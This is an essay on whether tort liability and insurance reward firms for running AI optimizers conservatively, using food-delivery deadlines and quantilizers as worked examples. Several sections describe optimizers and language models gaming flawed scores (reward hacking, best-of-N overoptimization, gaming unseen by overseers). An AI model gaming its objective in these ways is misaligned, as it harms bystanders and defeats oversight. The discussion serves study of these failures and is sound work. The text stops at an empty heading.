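# Liability and insurance as incentives to run AI optimizers conservatively

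## The choice a firm makes and how liability and insurance could pay for it

Many firms let software choose their delivery routes, prices, work schedules, machine settings and stock levels. Such software is an optimizer, which searches for the action that scores highest on a stated objective, such as lowest delivery cost. A firm can usually choose how aggressively to run its optimizer. An aggressive setting seeks the highest score available, while a conservative one gives up some of the score to reduce the chance or size of harm. Much of that harm falls on people outside the firm, such as pedestrians and other motorists. The firm therefore pays for prevention while others get much of the benefit, unless it also has to pay for their injuries. Courts can make it pay by ordering compensation. Insurers, who pay that compensation on the firm's behalf, can reward prevention in advance by charging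 careful firms less. Whether liability and insurance together repay a firm for its lost efficiency depends on how much it saves in compensation and premiums.

Suppose a company delivers restaurant meals by electric bike. An AI system assigns orders to riders, plans their routes and sets a time limit for each trip, and riders who run over lose money. The company can let the system assume an aggressive average speed of 25 kilometres per hour, which allows 12 minutes for a five-kilometre trip, or a conservative 15, which allows 20 minutes. Under the conservative setting, the company will probably need more riders to deliver the same number of meals, and some customers will go to a rival that promises faster delivery.

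Both speeds come from food delivery in China. Cheng (2025) reported in *New rules for food delivery sector* that the country's market regulator issued a recommended national standard in December 2025 under which delivery-time algorithms should assume no more than 15 kilometres per hour. Some platforms had been using the upper limit of 25.

### An objective that leaves things out

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of intelligent agents, starts from the operation mathematicians write as arg max, which takes a score for every possible action and returns the action with the highest score. If the dispatch system's score counts only minutes and wages, a plan that saves ten seconds by sending a rider the wrong way down a one-way street scores higher than the legal plan. This can happen without anyone intending it, because danger has no weight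 in the score and any saving, however small, outweighs it.

A score like delivery time usually tracks what the company wants, as long as the company does not optimize for it too hard. The breakdown under heavy optimization is known as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Selection alone causes part of the problem. Suppose the system's time estimates are right on average but sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The route with the shortest estimate is then especially likely to be one whose time the system has underestimated, and the rider has to make up the difference.

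A worse failure occurs when the system moves beyond ordinary plans. Among ordinary plans, shorter delivery times come from batching orders sensibly and choosing good streets. Once the system has used up those gains, only plans that break traffic law are faster. Demski and Garrabrant call this the extremal form of Goodhart's law and warn that weak optimization may give no sign of it beforehand. An uneventful trial at a low setting is therefore poor evidence that a higher setting is safe.

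China's delivery platforms have publicly faced a similar problem. Caixin Global's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021) described how riders for Meituan, one of the largest platforms, had to follow "shortest and fastest" routes that were often unsafe. An earlier magazine investigation had found that delivery workers were often instructed to go against traffic. According to Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026), the apps counted the whole time from acceptance to delivery and made no allowance for red lights, so riders ran them, though Meituan told Sixth Tone that it had previously estimated the waiting time, only less precisely. In August 2026, three platforms announced a system in which the app measures the wait with live traffic-light data and adds it to the deadline.

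A firm weighing a slower setting needs to know how many accidents the deadlines cause, which is much harder to say. The text-mining study *From algorithmic efficiency to cascading health burdens* found that many riders write online that they would stop breaking traffic rules if they had enough time, but riders have an obvious reason to blame the app. A review of the research, *Occupational injuries and health risks among food delivery riders in China*, says only that deadlines and late penalties may shape risk-taking. Shanghai's government counted 325 road accidents involving express and food delivery in the first half of 2019, with 5 deaths and 324 injuries, according to *Joint Infrastructure Planning and Order Assignment for On-Demand Food-Delivery Services* (2025). The count does not show how many of these accidents a longer deadline would have prevented.

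The company can hold back in two main ways. The first is mild optimization, which means deliberately stopping short of the highest-scoring action. The system might accept any plan within a few minutes of the best one, or it might be a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted set of ordinary actions. The company does not need a list of dangers, because the protection comes from staying close to plans it already trusts, so those plans have to be safe. If they come from past deliveries on which riders routinely ran red lights, a mild optimizer will keep producing deadlines that only a rider who runs red lights can meet.

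A verified bound is a limit on the system's behaviour that someone has mathematically proved to hold, given a model of the world and a written safety requirement. Here the requirement might be that no route uses a street against its legal direction and no deadline implies an average speed above 15 kilometres per hour. Engineers could meet it with a filter that rejects every plan breaking either rule, and then prove that no such plan can get past the filter. Within those limits, the system can optimize without restriction. The proof doesn't cover dangers missing from the written requirement, and it depends on an accurate map. If the map shows a one-way street pointing the wrong way, a plan that passes the filter can still send the rider into oncoming traffic. The proof also doesn't prevent the rider from choosing to go faster than the plan.

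Firms can also repair the objective itself, as the Chinese platforms did with red lights. That works for omissions someone has already noticed.

### Who pays for an injury

Suppose a rider on a 12-minute deadline hits a pedestrian. Tort liability is the legal duty, independent of any contract, to compensate people harmed by one's conduct or product. The pedestrian may have a claim against the rider, the contractor that employs the rider, the delivery company, or the firm that wrote the dispatch software. The delivery company is the deployer, the firm that uses the AI system in its operations. The software firm is the developer. A large platform can be both. When they are separate firms, the deployer normally chooses between the 12- and 20-minute settings and loses money on slower deliveries.

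Two American verdicts against Amazon's delivery arm give an idea of the amounts, although routing software did not decide either case. Claims Journal's *Jury Awards 78-Year Old Victim $56 Million for Crash* (2026) reports the larger, from Massachusetts, where a van crossed the centre line and left a man with brain injuries and an amputated leg. The driver had allegedly fallen asleep. Amazon first denied liability because the driver worked for a contractor, then accepted it, for that case only, a week before the trial. The highest award Amazon proposed to the jury was $37 million. Crisco's *$16.2M Verdict Wraps Trial Against Amazon Logistics Over Delivery Van Crash* (2024) reports that jurors in Georgia assigned 85% of the responsibility for a child's injuries to Amazon, for negligent training, and 10% to the driver. Using a contractor did not protect Amazon from liability in either case.

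*Elliott v. DoorDash*, a Colorado lawsuit over a crash in which Winthrop Elliott lost a leg, is closer to a claim against the platform's own incentives. Elliott alleges that DoorDash, the food delivery company, knows its platform rewards drivers for rushing. According to Colorado Politics' *DoorDash must produce data on driver crashes, Colorado Supreme Court agrees*, the trial judge ordered the company to hand over three years of collision reports, along with any changes it had made to the app in response to crashes or reports of distracted driving. If a firm keeps a record of its optimizer's settings, an injured person's lawyers will probably ask for it. The record may help a firm that chose the conservative setting and hurt one that considered it and declined.

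Most firms insure against such claims. In underwriting, an insurer decides whether to cover a risk, on what conditions and at what price, which is called the premium. The firm still pays the deductible, which is the first slice of a loss, and anything above the policy limit, which is the most the insurer will pay. Those amounts, plus whatever the policy excludes, are the firm's retained loss. With a limit of $5 million, a $56 million judgment would leave the firm to pay at least $51 million. A company with too few assets to pay its retained loss is judgment-proof. It can lose no more than it owns, so harm beyond that amount gives it no added reason to be careful.

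Insurance can easily make matters worse, because a firm has less reason to take care once someone else pays for its losses. This is called moral hazard. If the delivery company's premium is the same at 12 minutes as at 20, the company keeps all the extra revenue from the faster setting and passes most of the cost of accidents to its insurer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, writes that insurers can counter this by leaving part of each loss with the firm, pricing each firm's own risk, monitoring what the firm does, making cover conditional on certain practices, and refusing claims when the firm breaks the terms. Insurance reduces harm overall only when these measures prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk and so has an interest in the idea, but his paper fairly covers insurers who failed at it. He expects insurance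 to help most with rare catastrophes that strike people other than a firm's customers, and much less with small risks and with accidents involving a firm's own product, where market pressure already discourages carelessness.

### The break-even test

The conservative setting pays off for the delivery company when its extra operating cost is less than the combined value of lower premiums, lower retained losses, and the cover or contracts the company would otherwise lose.

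The extra operating cost is the added rider hours and the lost orders. The saving in premiums is the difference between what an insurer would charge at 12 minutes and at 20. The saving in retained losses is an average over many years, because in most years no judgment will exceed the policy limit, but in a rare year one may far exceed it. The last item is all or nothing, because an insurer may refuse to renew the policy, or a restaurant chain may drop a delivery firm that cannot show adequate cover.

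If the insurer pays a claim in full, the accident costs the firm nothing unless the insurer adjusts the premium, either after the claim or in advance according to how conservatively the firm runs its optimizer. Losses above the deductible and below the limit therefore give the firm a financial reason to prevent accidents only to the extent that the premium reflects them.

A conservative setting can fail this test and still be worth having, because the test leaves out any benefit that never reaches the firm's accounts. Under the usual standard in the economics of accidents, which Trout takes as his baseline, a firm should add precautions until the next one costs as much as it benefits everyone, victims included. The gap between the two tests is one reason governments sometimes set the limit themselves, as China's did with the 15-kilometre rule. Shine's *Rules out for riders who deliver food*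 reports that earlier guidelines had already told platforms not to judge riders by the "strictest algorithm". Neither Cheng nor Sixth Tone mentions an insurer in the story.

### Where the test fails

A firm may not be liable for the harm its optimizer causes. In *Cooper v. Lyft, Inc* (2026), the Ohio Court of Appeals ruled against Brittney Cooper, who was harmed while driving for Lyft. According to *Linking Riders, Not Liability*, a summary by the law firm Marshall Dennehey, she argued that Lyft owed its drivers a duty of care because it controlled the platform, set safety policies and matched drivers with riders. The court instead applied the ordinary rule that a business hiring independent contractors is generally not liable for injuries arising from their work. Where that rule holds, a more conservative setting that protects drivers does not reduce the platform's liability. But in September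 2026, an Indiana appeals court held that DoorDash may owe a duty of care to other motorists, whom it allegedly endangers by rewarding its drivers for speed and for using the app at the wheel (Kang, 2026, *DoorDash Incentivizes Speeding Drivers, Ind. Panel Says*). That ruling only revives the claim, and DoorDash could still win.

The insurer may be unable to tell the two settings apart. Proeve, in *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, points out that existing AI governance scores show whether a system meets a regulatory standard, but not the likelihood or cost of a liability loss. Firms also withhold data that they fear someone could use against them, and the *Elliott* order suggests the fear is reasonable. According to a summary by the British technology trade body techUK (2026), Sue Turner, a non-executive director of an insurer, said that an AI system can work for months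 and then fail because the data feeding it have shifted. An insurer that cannot tell the settings apart will charge the same premium for both or decline to cover either.

No insurer appears to offer a discount specifically for mild optimization, though a private arrangement with a single client could exist without any public trace. The closest product on the market is a car policy from Lemonade, an American insurer, which charges 50% less for every mile a customer drives with Tesla's Full Self-Driving system switched on, an offer that began in Arizona in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026). Lemonade can do this because the car transmits which miles the system drove. The discount rewards using the system, and Lemonade advertises no further reduction for a gentler driving style. Every mile also gets the same 50%, although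 by Tesla's own figures, on which Lemonade relies, the system cuts crashes by 63% off the highway and by only 14% on it.

Insurance offers for business AI are tied even more loosely to how hard a firm runs its optimizer. Kovrr's *Receive Up to a 20% Discount on Your AI Insurance Premium*, a software vendor's advertisement, offers the discount to firms that assess their risk with its product. Armilla's *From ISO/IEC 42001 Certification to Insurable AI* (2025) describes underwriting that draws on certification to an international standard for managing AI. A delivery company could benefit from either while running its optimizer at full strength, as long as it had completed the assessment or certification. techUK's *Understanding AI insurance and the role it plays in AI assurance* makes the broader claim that firms with robust governance, testing and monitoring pay lower premiums. Limiting an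 optimizer might one day count as one of those measures.

Finally, the saving may be too small. A discount can't exceed the premium, so if the slower setting costs more than the whole premium plus the expected retained losses, no discount will close the gap, and only the threat of losing cover or a contract could. Some of the benefit also goes to others. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fire insurance, where a fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours. The owner has no reason to count that benefit, but an insurer covering most of the street does. A delivery company is in the owner's position, and it pays for caution on every order while the accidents it prevents are few. In the Colorado case, DoorDash put its volume at 34 million deliveries a week. At that volume, a setting that cost ten cents more per delivery would cost about $177 million a year, more than three times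 the Massachusetts verdict.

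## Measuring what a conservative setting costs

The delivery company cannot apply the break-even test until it knows how much extra the conservative setting costs to run. That depends on how the company restrains the optimizer. It can stop the search early, add safety margins, filter each plan before anyone acts on it, or quantilize, and each method reduces efficiency differently.

### Stopping at a good-enough answer

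Most planning problems have far too many possible plans for a computer to check one by one. A solver, the software that searches for the best plan, therefore keeps track of the cheapest plan found so far and a proven floor, a cost that no plan can go below. Suppose that for one lunch hour the cheapest plan so far costs $10,000 and the floor is $9,900. No other plan can save more than another $100. As the search continues, the solver finds cheaper plans and raises the floor by ruling out whole groups of expensive ones, until the cost of the cheapest plan equals the floor. The company can tell the solver to stop once the gap falls to, say, 2%.

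The loss from stopping early is easy to measure, because the solver reports a gap when it stops and the loss on its own score can't exceed that gap. The loss is often much smaller, since solvers tend to find a very good plan early and spend the remaining time proving that no other plan is better.

Stopping early adds little safety, though. The solver ranks plans by minutes and wages from the start, so the plan it holds when it stops may still send a rider the wrong way down a one-way street. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), which announces work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, describes a more general objection to asking a system for a good-enough score. The instruction doesn't rule out maximizing, which is a very effective way to reach such a score.

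### Adding margins against uncertain data

Delivery plans rest on estimates of travel times and kitchen delays. Assuming the worst value for every estimate produces a very safe and very expensive plan. *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) presents a method that lets the planner choose how many estimates may go wrong at once, a number called Γ (gamma). For any candidate plan, the method finds the Γ estimates whose errors would hurt that plan most, sets them to their worst values, and requires the plan to stay within its limit anyway. Setting Γ to zero means trusting every estimate.

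"The Price of Robustness" (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) includes a test problem with 200 items, each with a value and a weight. The goal is to choose the most valuable load that weighs no more than 4,000 units, when any weight may be off by up to 10%. Ignoring the errors gives a load worth 5,592. Guarding against errors in all 200 weights lowers that to 5,283, a loss of 5.5%. Guarding against errors in about 37 weights gives 5,506, a loss of 1.5%, and the chance that the load exceeds the limit is then at most 0.57%. Partial protection keeps the risk this low because some items turn out heavier than expected and others lighter, so the errors largely cancel.

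That guarantee assumes that the errors are independent and as likely to be high as low. Travel times in a city aren't independent, because a rainstorm slows every street at once. A delivery company that used the method with Γ at 37 would miss its deadlines far more often than 0.57% of the time. The Chinese standard of 15 kilometres per hour works more like full protection, since it applies the margin to every trip.

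The company may be able to estimate the cost of a small margin without running any new plans. Many solvers output a shadow price for each limit, the amount the score would change if the limit moved by one unit. If one more minute of margin on every deadline has a shadow price of $400 a day, two minutes will cost about $800 a day. Process engineers use the same arithmetic when they hold a reactor a few degrees below its maximum temperature. The estimate is good only near the current setting, so the company has to run the planner again for a jump from 12 minutes to 20.

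### Filtering each action as it comes

A run-time filter checks an optimizer's proposed actions before they are carried out, without changing the optimizer. It uses a model to predict where each action leads, then checks whether a simple fallback, such as stopping the machine or using a standard route, could still keep the system within its verified bound from that point. If so, the action goes ahead. If not, the filter substitutes the fallback or the nearest permitted action. Engineers only need proofs about the filter and the fallback, which are simple.

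The running cost is the share of actions the filter blocks multiplied by the average loss per block. If the filter blocks 2% of plans and the fallback costs 25% more than the blocked plan, it adds 0.5% to operating costs. The filter's log records both numbers. Blocks may cluster at peak hours, when the fallback is most expensive, so the company should calculate this cost hour by hour instead of using yearly averages.

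Two features of filters raise the cost. A proof has to cover the worst case the model allows, so the bound is usually stricter than the real danger threshold and the filter blocks some harmless plans. The optimizer may also have no information about the filter and keep proposing plans that will fail. Building the same limits into the optimizer's search avoids much of that waste, because the optimizer then finds the best permitted plan. The company keeps the filter as a backstop. Either way, the optimizer will choose plans at the limit, and those plans will tend to run into any danger the written requirement omits.

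### Quantilizing

A quantilizer needs a score, a number q between 0 and 1, and a trusted set of ordinary actions with how often each occurs. The company might use the plans its human dispatchers made last year. The quantilizer ranks those plans by score and keeps the best ones until together they account for a fraction q of everything the dispatchers did. It then picks one at random, in proportion to how often the dispatchers used it. With q at 0.1, the pick comes from the top tenth. With q at 1, the system imitates the dispatchers, and as q shrinks towards zero, its choice narrows to the highest-scoring plan they used.

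The method puts a ceiling on expected harm, and the proof is short. Let D(a) be the probability that the dispatchers choose plan a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. The quantilizer drops most plans and rescales the rest so that their probabilities again add up to 1. Since the kept plans made up a fraction q, rescaling divides each probability by q, and a plan that straddles the cut-off gets less than that. So for every plan:

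Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm that plan a does, which can be zero but never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives:

expected harm under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under D

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most ten times the expected harm of the dispatchers, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. Nobody has to know what the harms are, because these multiples don't depend on c. *Explained simply quantilizers*, an online explanation, treats Taylor's optimality theorem as the important part of her work. The theorem is roughly that, if we know only that the trusted actions do limited harm on average, no other method that stays as close to those actions gives a better guarantee.

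A safety manager will not see a ceiling of ten times the current accident rate as cautious. That ceiling is a worst case, and *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives numbers that show how it can arise. The paper uses them for three possible outputs of a text generator, but they apply equally well to three delivery plans. Plans A and B each make up 49% of past practice, and C makes up 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the flawed score rates them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst plan ranks first. The quantilizer's results can be calculated from these numbers.

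| q | How often it picks plan C | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitates past practice) | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.40 |

Plan C becomes more common by a factor of exactly 1/q, the most the bound allows. Quality still improves at first, because the quantilizer also drops plan B. Going from q = 0.5 to full optimization would reduce the company's quality by more than half, even without a lawsuit. The gain depends on good high-scoring plans outnumbering bad ones. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion for systems that learn from a faulty score.

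The guarantee has limits for a firm making thousands of decisions a day. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If each delivery carries its own separate risk, the harms add up and the total stays under the same ceiling. If the harm comes from a combination, such as three plans in a row that send riders through the same junction, the factors multiply, and at q = 0.1 a given sequence of three can become up to a thousand times more likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* deals with this by quantilizing over whole courses of action, using an algorithm that is not fundamentally harder to compute than ordinary optimization.

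The proof also assumes that harm cannot be negative. Injuries to bystanders meet that condition, but the effects that the score leaves out may also include benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that the advantage disappears if those hidden benefits have no upper limit. In that case, if hidden harms do have a limit, either full optimization or plain imitation gives the best guarantee.

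A firm can approximate a quantilizer without ranking its whole history by sampling N ordinary plans and taking the best, a method called best-of-N. A plan can be chosen only if it is drawn, which has a probability of at most N times its ordinary probability, so expected harm is at most N times the trusted level. Best-of-10 has the same limit on expected harm as a 0.1-quantilizer, but the chosen plan ranks lower on average, at about the 91st percentile of past plans instead of the 95th.

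### What tests of quantilizers have found

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games in which the score given to the system differed from what the designer wanted. In Mountain Car, a car should reach a finish line quickly, but the score rewarded it for sitting far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot should hop forward, but the score measured how far it leaned forward. In Video Pinball, the score was the game's own points, but the designer wanted to rule out a trick in which the player nudges the table to keep the ball trapped between two bumpers. Carey had between 380 (Video Pinball) and 3,835 (Hopper) recordings of people playing each game. The quantilizers learned to imitate only the top-scoring fraction q of the recordings, with q between 0.5 and 0.01. Carey compared the quantilizers with a system that imitated all the recordings and with one trained to get the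 highest score.

The fully trained optimizers gamed the score in all three games and did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers beat them every time. But only the strictest quantilizer in Hopper, with q at 0.01, was clearly better than plain imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even though Video Pinball was the one game where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey points out that his quantilizers learned from a sample of human play and only approximated the ideal, which may explain some of the gap. In his test, quantilizing added little protection beyond what came from staying close to human behaviour.

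*When to use quantilization* gives a rule of thumb that quantilizing is best when some fairly common actions are much better than the average one, and that imitation is better otherwise. A company can check this by comparing the top-scoring tenth of last year's plans with the average plan. If the two are close, a quantilizer would do little better than the company's dispatchers.

Nobody appears to have published a newer test of a quantilizer itself, but there is recent work on related methods, mostly in language models. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied best-of-N selection, which picks the highest-scoring of N answers from a language model. As N rises, the chosen answer's score keeps rising, but its true quality often rises and then falls. They prove that, under common conditions, true quality either moves in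 one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. A company that can measure true quality on a sample could therefore find the peak by trying a few settings. Any setting beyond the peak costs the company money, regardless of legal liability.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar result in theory, which it calls Goldilocks' law. With a flawed objective, a sufficiently limited system can improve on today's performance, while a sufficiently capable one causes catastrophe. Other methods, including one by Laidlaw and colleagues summarized in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), penalize the system for straying from a known baseline. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that a pessimistic way of choosing among samples beats plain best-of-N, though in a simplified model. *MONA* (2025), a paper on another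 way to stop systems gaming their scores, observes that the right strength of restraint is hard to judge, especially when the people overseeing the system can't see the gaming happen.

### Published results from real operations

The best-documented cases come from cooling data centres, where an optimizer sets pumps, fans and temperatures and a mistake can overheat the servers. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (DeepMind, 2018) describes a system that Google let run its cooling directly. The system discarded actions it was unsure about, a separate local controller checked the rest against fixed limits, and operators could take over at any time. The engineers deliberately kept it within a narrower range than it could have used, and acknowledged that this gave up some energy savings. It still cut cooling energy by about 12% at launch and about 30% nine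 months later. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a system trained on past operating records saved 14 to 21% of cooling energy over 2,000 hours in a working data centre, without breaking any safety limit.

Both results measure the saving against the ordinary controls that the AI replaced. They show that a tightly limited optimizer can still save a lot, but not how much more a looser one would have saved, which a firm needs to know when choosing between settings. Simulation comes closer to measuring that difference. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, penalized a system for changing its own ability to do other tasks, in order to discourage side effects. In a game-like world based on Conway's Game of Life, the penalty did not reduce performance on the intended task. The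 game has no rival offering faster delivery, so the result is weak evidence about a company whose customers care about speed.

### Why the forecast usually exaggerates the cost

If the company asks its planning software to forecast the savings from the aggressive and conservative settings, the difference between the two forecasts will usually be too large. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the cause in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It is the same selection effect that makes the route with the shortest estimate likely to be an underestimated one, and a harder search selects more strongly for favourable errors. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to an auction, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

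In a small example, the software compares ten plans. Their real savings average $2,000 a day, with a standard deviation of $1,000, and the estimates have random errors with the same standard deviation. On the aggressive setting, the software picks the plan with the highest estimate, and on the conservative setting it picks at random from the three highest.

| Setting | Forecast saving per day | Real saving per day |
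|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | $4,176 | $3,088 |
| Conservative | $3,507 | $2,753 |
| Cost of caution | $669 | $335 |

Real differences and errors contribute equally to the estimates here, so over many such choices, an average of half the apparent advantage is error, and caution costs half the forecast amount. If the errors were twice as large as the real differences, caution would cost only a fifth of the forecast. With better data, the forecast would need less correction.

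The example assumes well-behaved errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that the outcome depends on how often extreme errors occur compared with extreme real gains. When extreme errors are more common, optimizing harder can lower the real result, and a conservative setting then gives a better one.

But the forecast can also be too low. Planning software usually counts rider hours and leaves out the customers who switch to a faster rival. That loss can easily outweigh the correction for the optimizer's curse, which only adjusts the part of the cost that the software has estimated.

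### Running the back-test and the trial

In a back-test, the company replays past orders through both settings and compares the results. It should give each setting only the information available at the time, then score the plans with the travel times riders recorded. If it scores plans with the same estimates used to choose them, the scores will repeat the errors the search selected for.

The replay also has to handle routes nobody rode. The conservative setting mostly picks familiar routes with recorded times, while the aggressive one picks more unusual routes whose times the software estimates. The replay is therefore least reliable for the aggressive setting, where its results look best. The recorded times are also a problem because they include fast trips by riders who ran red lights. The back-test will treat those times as achievable, which makes the 12-minute deadline look better than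 it is and the 20-minute one look more expensive than it is. Phone location data could show how much of the recorded speed came from breaking traffic law.

Rare dangers are harder to catch because a sample of ordinary plans will seldom contain them. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple model of the problem for language models. Suppose 1% of a system's ordinary outputs are bad and the score mistakenly ranks them above good ones. A reviewer checking ordinary outputs would find the score almost always right. In an example worked with the paper's formula, moderate optimization pressure raises the share of bad outputs from 1% to 60%, and doubling the pressure raises it above 99%.

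They propose choosing the outputs for expert review from those the optimized system would favour, with extra weight on its unusual ones. In their experiments on clinical notes, correcting the score with these reviews reduced the gaming, while correcting it with reviews of ordinary outputs did not. For the delivery company, this means having someone who knows the streets review the strangest plans the aggressive setting proposes before any rider follows one.

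A live trial avoids many of these problems. The company can randomly assign each district a setting and reshuffle every day, so that weather and holidays affect both settings equally. If the cost per order in a district varies by about 5% from day to day, detecting a difference of 1% takes roughly 400 district-days under each setting, or about six weeks in a city with 20 districts. Riders who cross district boundaries blur the comparison. Customers also blur it because they may need months to notice that a rival is faster, so the company should keep a few districts on the conservative setting well after the trial ends and track how many customers stay.

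Six weeks can be long enough to measure what caution costs but too short to measure its effect on accidents. Suppose the aggressive setting causes one serious injury per million deliveries and the conservative setting causes half as many. Detecting that difference reliably would take nearly 50 million deliveries under each setting. DoorDash would need about three weeks at the volume it reported in the Colorado case. A company making 50,000 deliveries a week would need more than 35 years.

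## Estimating the tort liability a conservative setting avoids

A company that knows what its conservative setting costs still has to estimate how much the setting saves. Preventing an injury saves the company money only if the victim would have made a claim and the company would have had to pay. The company's liability is roughly the number of injuries, times the share that lead to a paid claim, times the average payment. The conservative setting reduces the number of injuries and may also reduce the share that lead to payment, because a company that took care has a better defence when accidents still happen. How much the defence improves depends on how a court would judge the choice between a 12-minute deadline and a 20-minute one.

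### When the faster setting is negligent

An injured pedestrian would normally sue the delivery company for negligence, or failure to take reasonable care. The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore. Under Judge Learned Hand's test, known as the Hand formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent when its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

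Both settings carry some risk, so the company has to compare the extra cost of the slower one with the extra harm it prevents. Suppose again that the 12-minute setting causes one serious injury per million deliveries and the 20-minute setting causes half as many. Suppose also that a serious injury does $1 million of harm on average and that the slower setting costs ten cents more per delivery. Per million deliveries:

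- extra cost of the slower setting: 1,000,000 × $0.10 = $100,000
- harm it prevents: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000

The 12-minute setting fails the test, and would fail it as long as the slower setting cost less than 50 cents extra per delivery. But if the slower setting prevented only one injury in every 20 million deliveries, the harm avoided would be $50,000 per million deliveries and the company would not be negligent. The result depends on the accident rates, which a small company may need decades of deliveries to measure. At trial, each side would hire an expert to estimate them, and the injured person would have the burden of proof.

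The injured person's lawyers can choose which omitted precaution to criticize, and they need only one that was worth its cost, so the company can't defend itself just by showing that a 20-minute deadline is too expensive. If a 16-minute deadline would have cost three cents more per delivery and prevented 0.3 injuries per million deliveries, then for every million deliveries the company saved $30,000 by exposing others to $300,000 of harm. An optimizer with an adjustable limit gives the lawyers many such settings to choose from.

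The two sides may also disagree about what to include in B. The company will want to count the orders it loses to a faster rival. An economist would say the rival gains those orders, so the only loss to society is that some customers wait longer for lunch. Jurors rarely do this arithmetic. Judges usually ask them what a reasonably careful company would have done, so the formula is more useful for identifying settings that will be hard to defend than for predicting a verdict.

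### Why common practice is only a partial defence

The company may reply that all its rivals promise 12 minutes. Hand addressed that argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs without working radio receivers had missed storm warnings and lost their barges in a gale. Few tug owners supplied receivers at the time, but Hand's court still found the tugs unseaworthy, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can decide that it wasn't enough.

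Falling behind common practice is more damaging. In the trial over a fatal Tesla crash, engineering professor Mary Cummings testified that other carmakers already blocked their driver-assistance systems on unsuitable roads (Transport Topics, *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Says*). Once a few large delivery companies adopt slower deadlines, the others will find it harder to argue that such deadlines are impractical.

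### The milder setting as an alternative design

The pedestrian might also sue the firm that made the dispatch software, claiming its design was defective. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, which many state courts follow, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. The pedestrian would usually have to show that the alternative was practical and affordable when the maker sold the product.

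Proving that a machine could have been designed more safely can be expensive, because an engineer may have to design and test a safer version. An optimizer sold with a conservative setting already contains a safer version that the developer built and tested, and customers who use it show that a business can run on it. A quantilizer described only in research papers would be much weaker evidence, since nobody has shown that it works in that product.

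The developer can still argue that the alternative is no safer overall. A filter that bars one-way shortcuts, for example, might make trips longer and send riders along busier roads. The developer can also point out that the delivery company chose the setting. Product liability generally applies to firms that sell a product, so a delivery company that only uses the software would face a negligence claim instead. The pedestrian's lawyers would use the same evidence about the milder setting in either claim.

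### Whether American law treats AI as a product

American courts disagree on whether software is a product. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency* that the 1998 restatement deals with "tangible personal property", which doesn't obviously include a dispatch algorithm. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida trial court nevertheless treated Lyft's app as a product in a suit by a man injured by a Lyft driver. Other courts have classed apps as services.

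In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the best-known ruling on an AI system, a mother sued a chatbot's maker after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed over the app's design, as distinct from the ideas its conversations expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could review the ruling. A claim that a route planner set an unsafe deadline would probably fit that distinction more easily, because it has little to do with expression.

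*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) is closer to the delivery company's situation. Three young men died in a car crash after one of them opened a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. Their parents alleged that the app's reward system encouraged users to drive fast. A federal appeals court held that the law shielding websites from liability for users' posts did not protect Snap from a claim about its own design.

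The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law. It does not appear to have become law. A California statute in force since January 2026 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. A delivery company sued there can still dispute negligence and causation.

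Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state liability rules. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a suit over a missing airbag because a federal rule had deliberately let carmakers choose among safety devices. No comparable federal rule governs how hard a route planner may optimize. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and asked for draft legislation to override them, but an executive order can't abolish an injured person's claim under state law. Unless Congress acts, a delivery company should assume that ordinary state negligence law applies to its choice of setting.

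### Europe's new product rules

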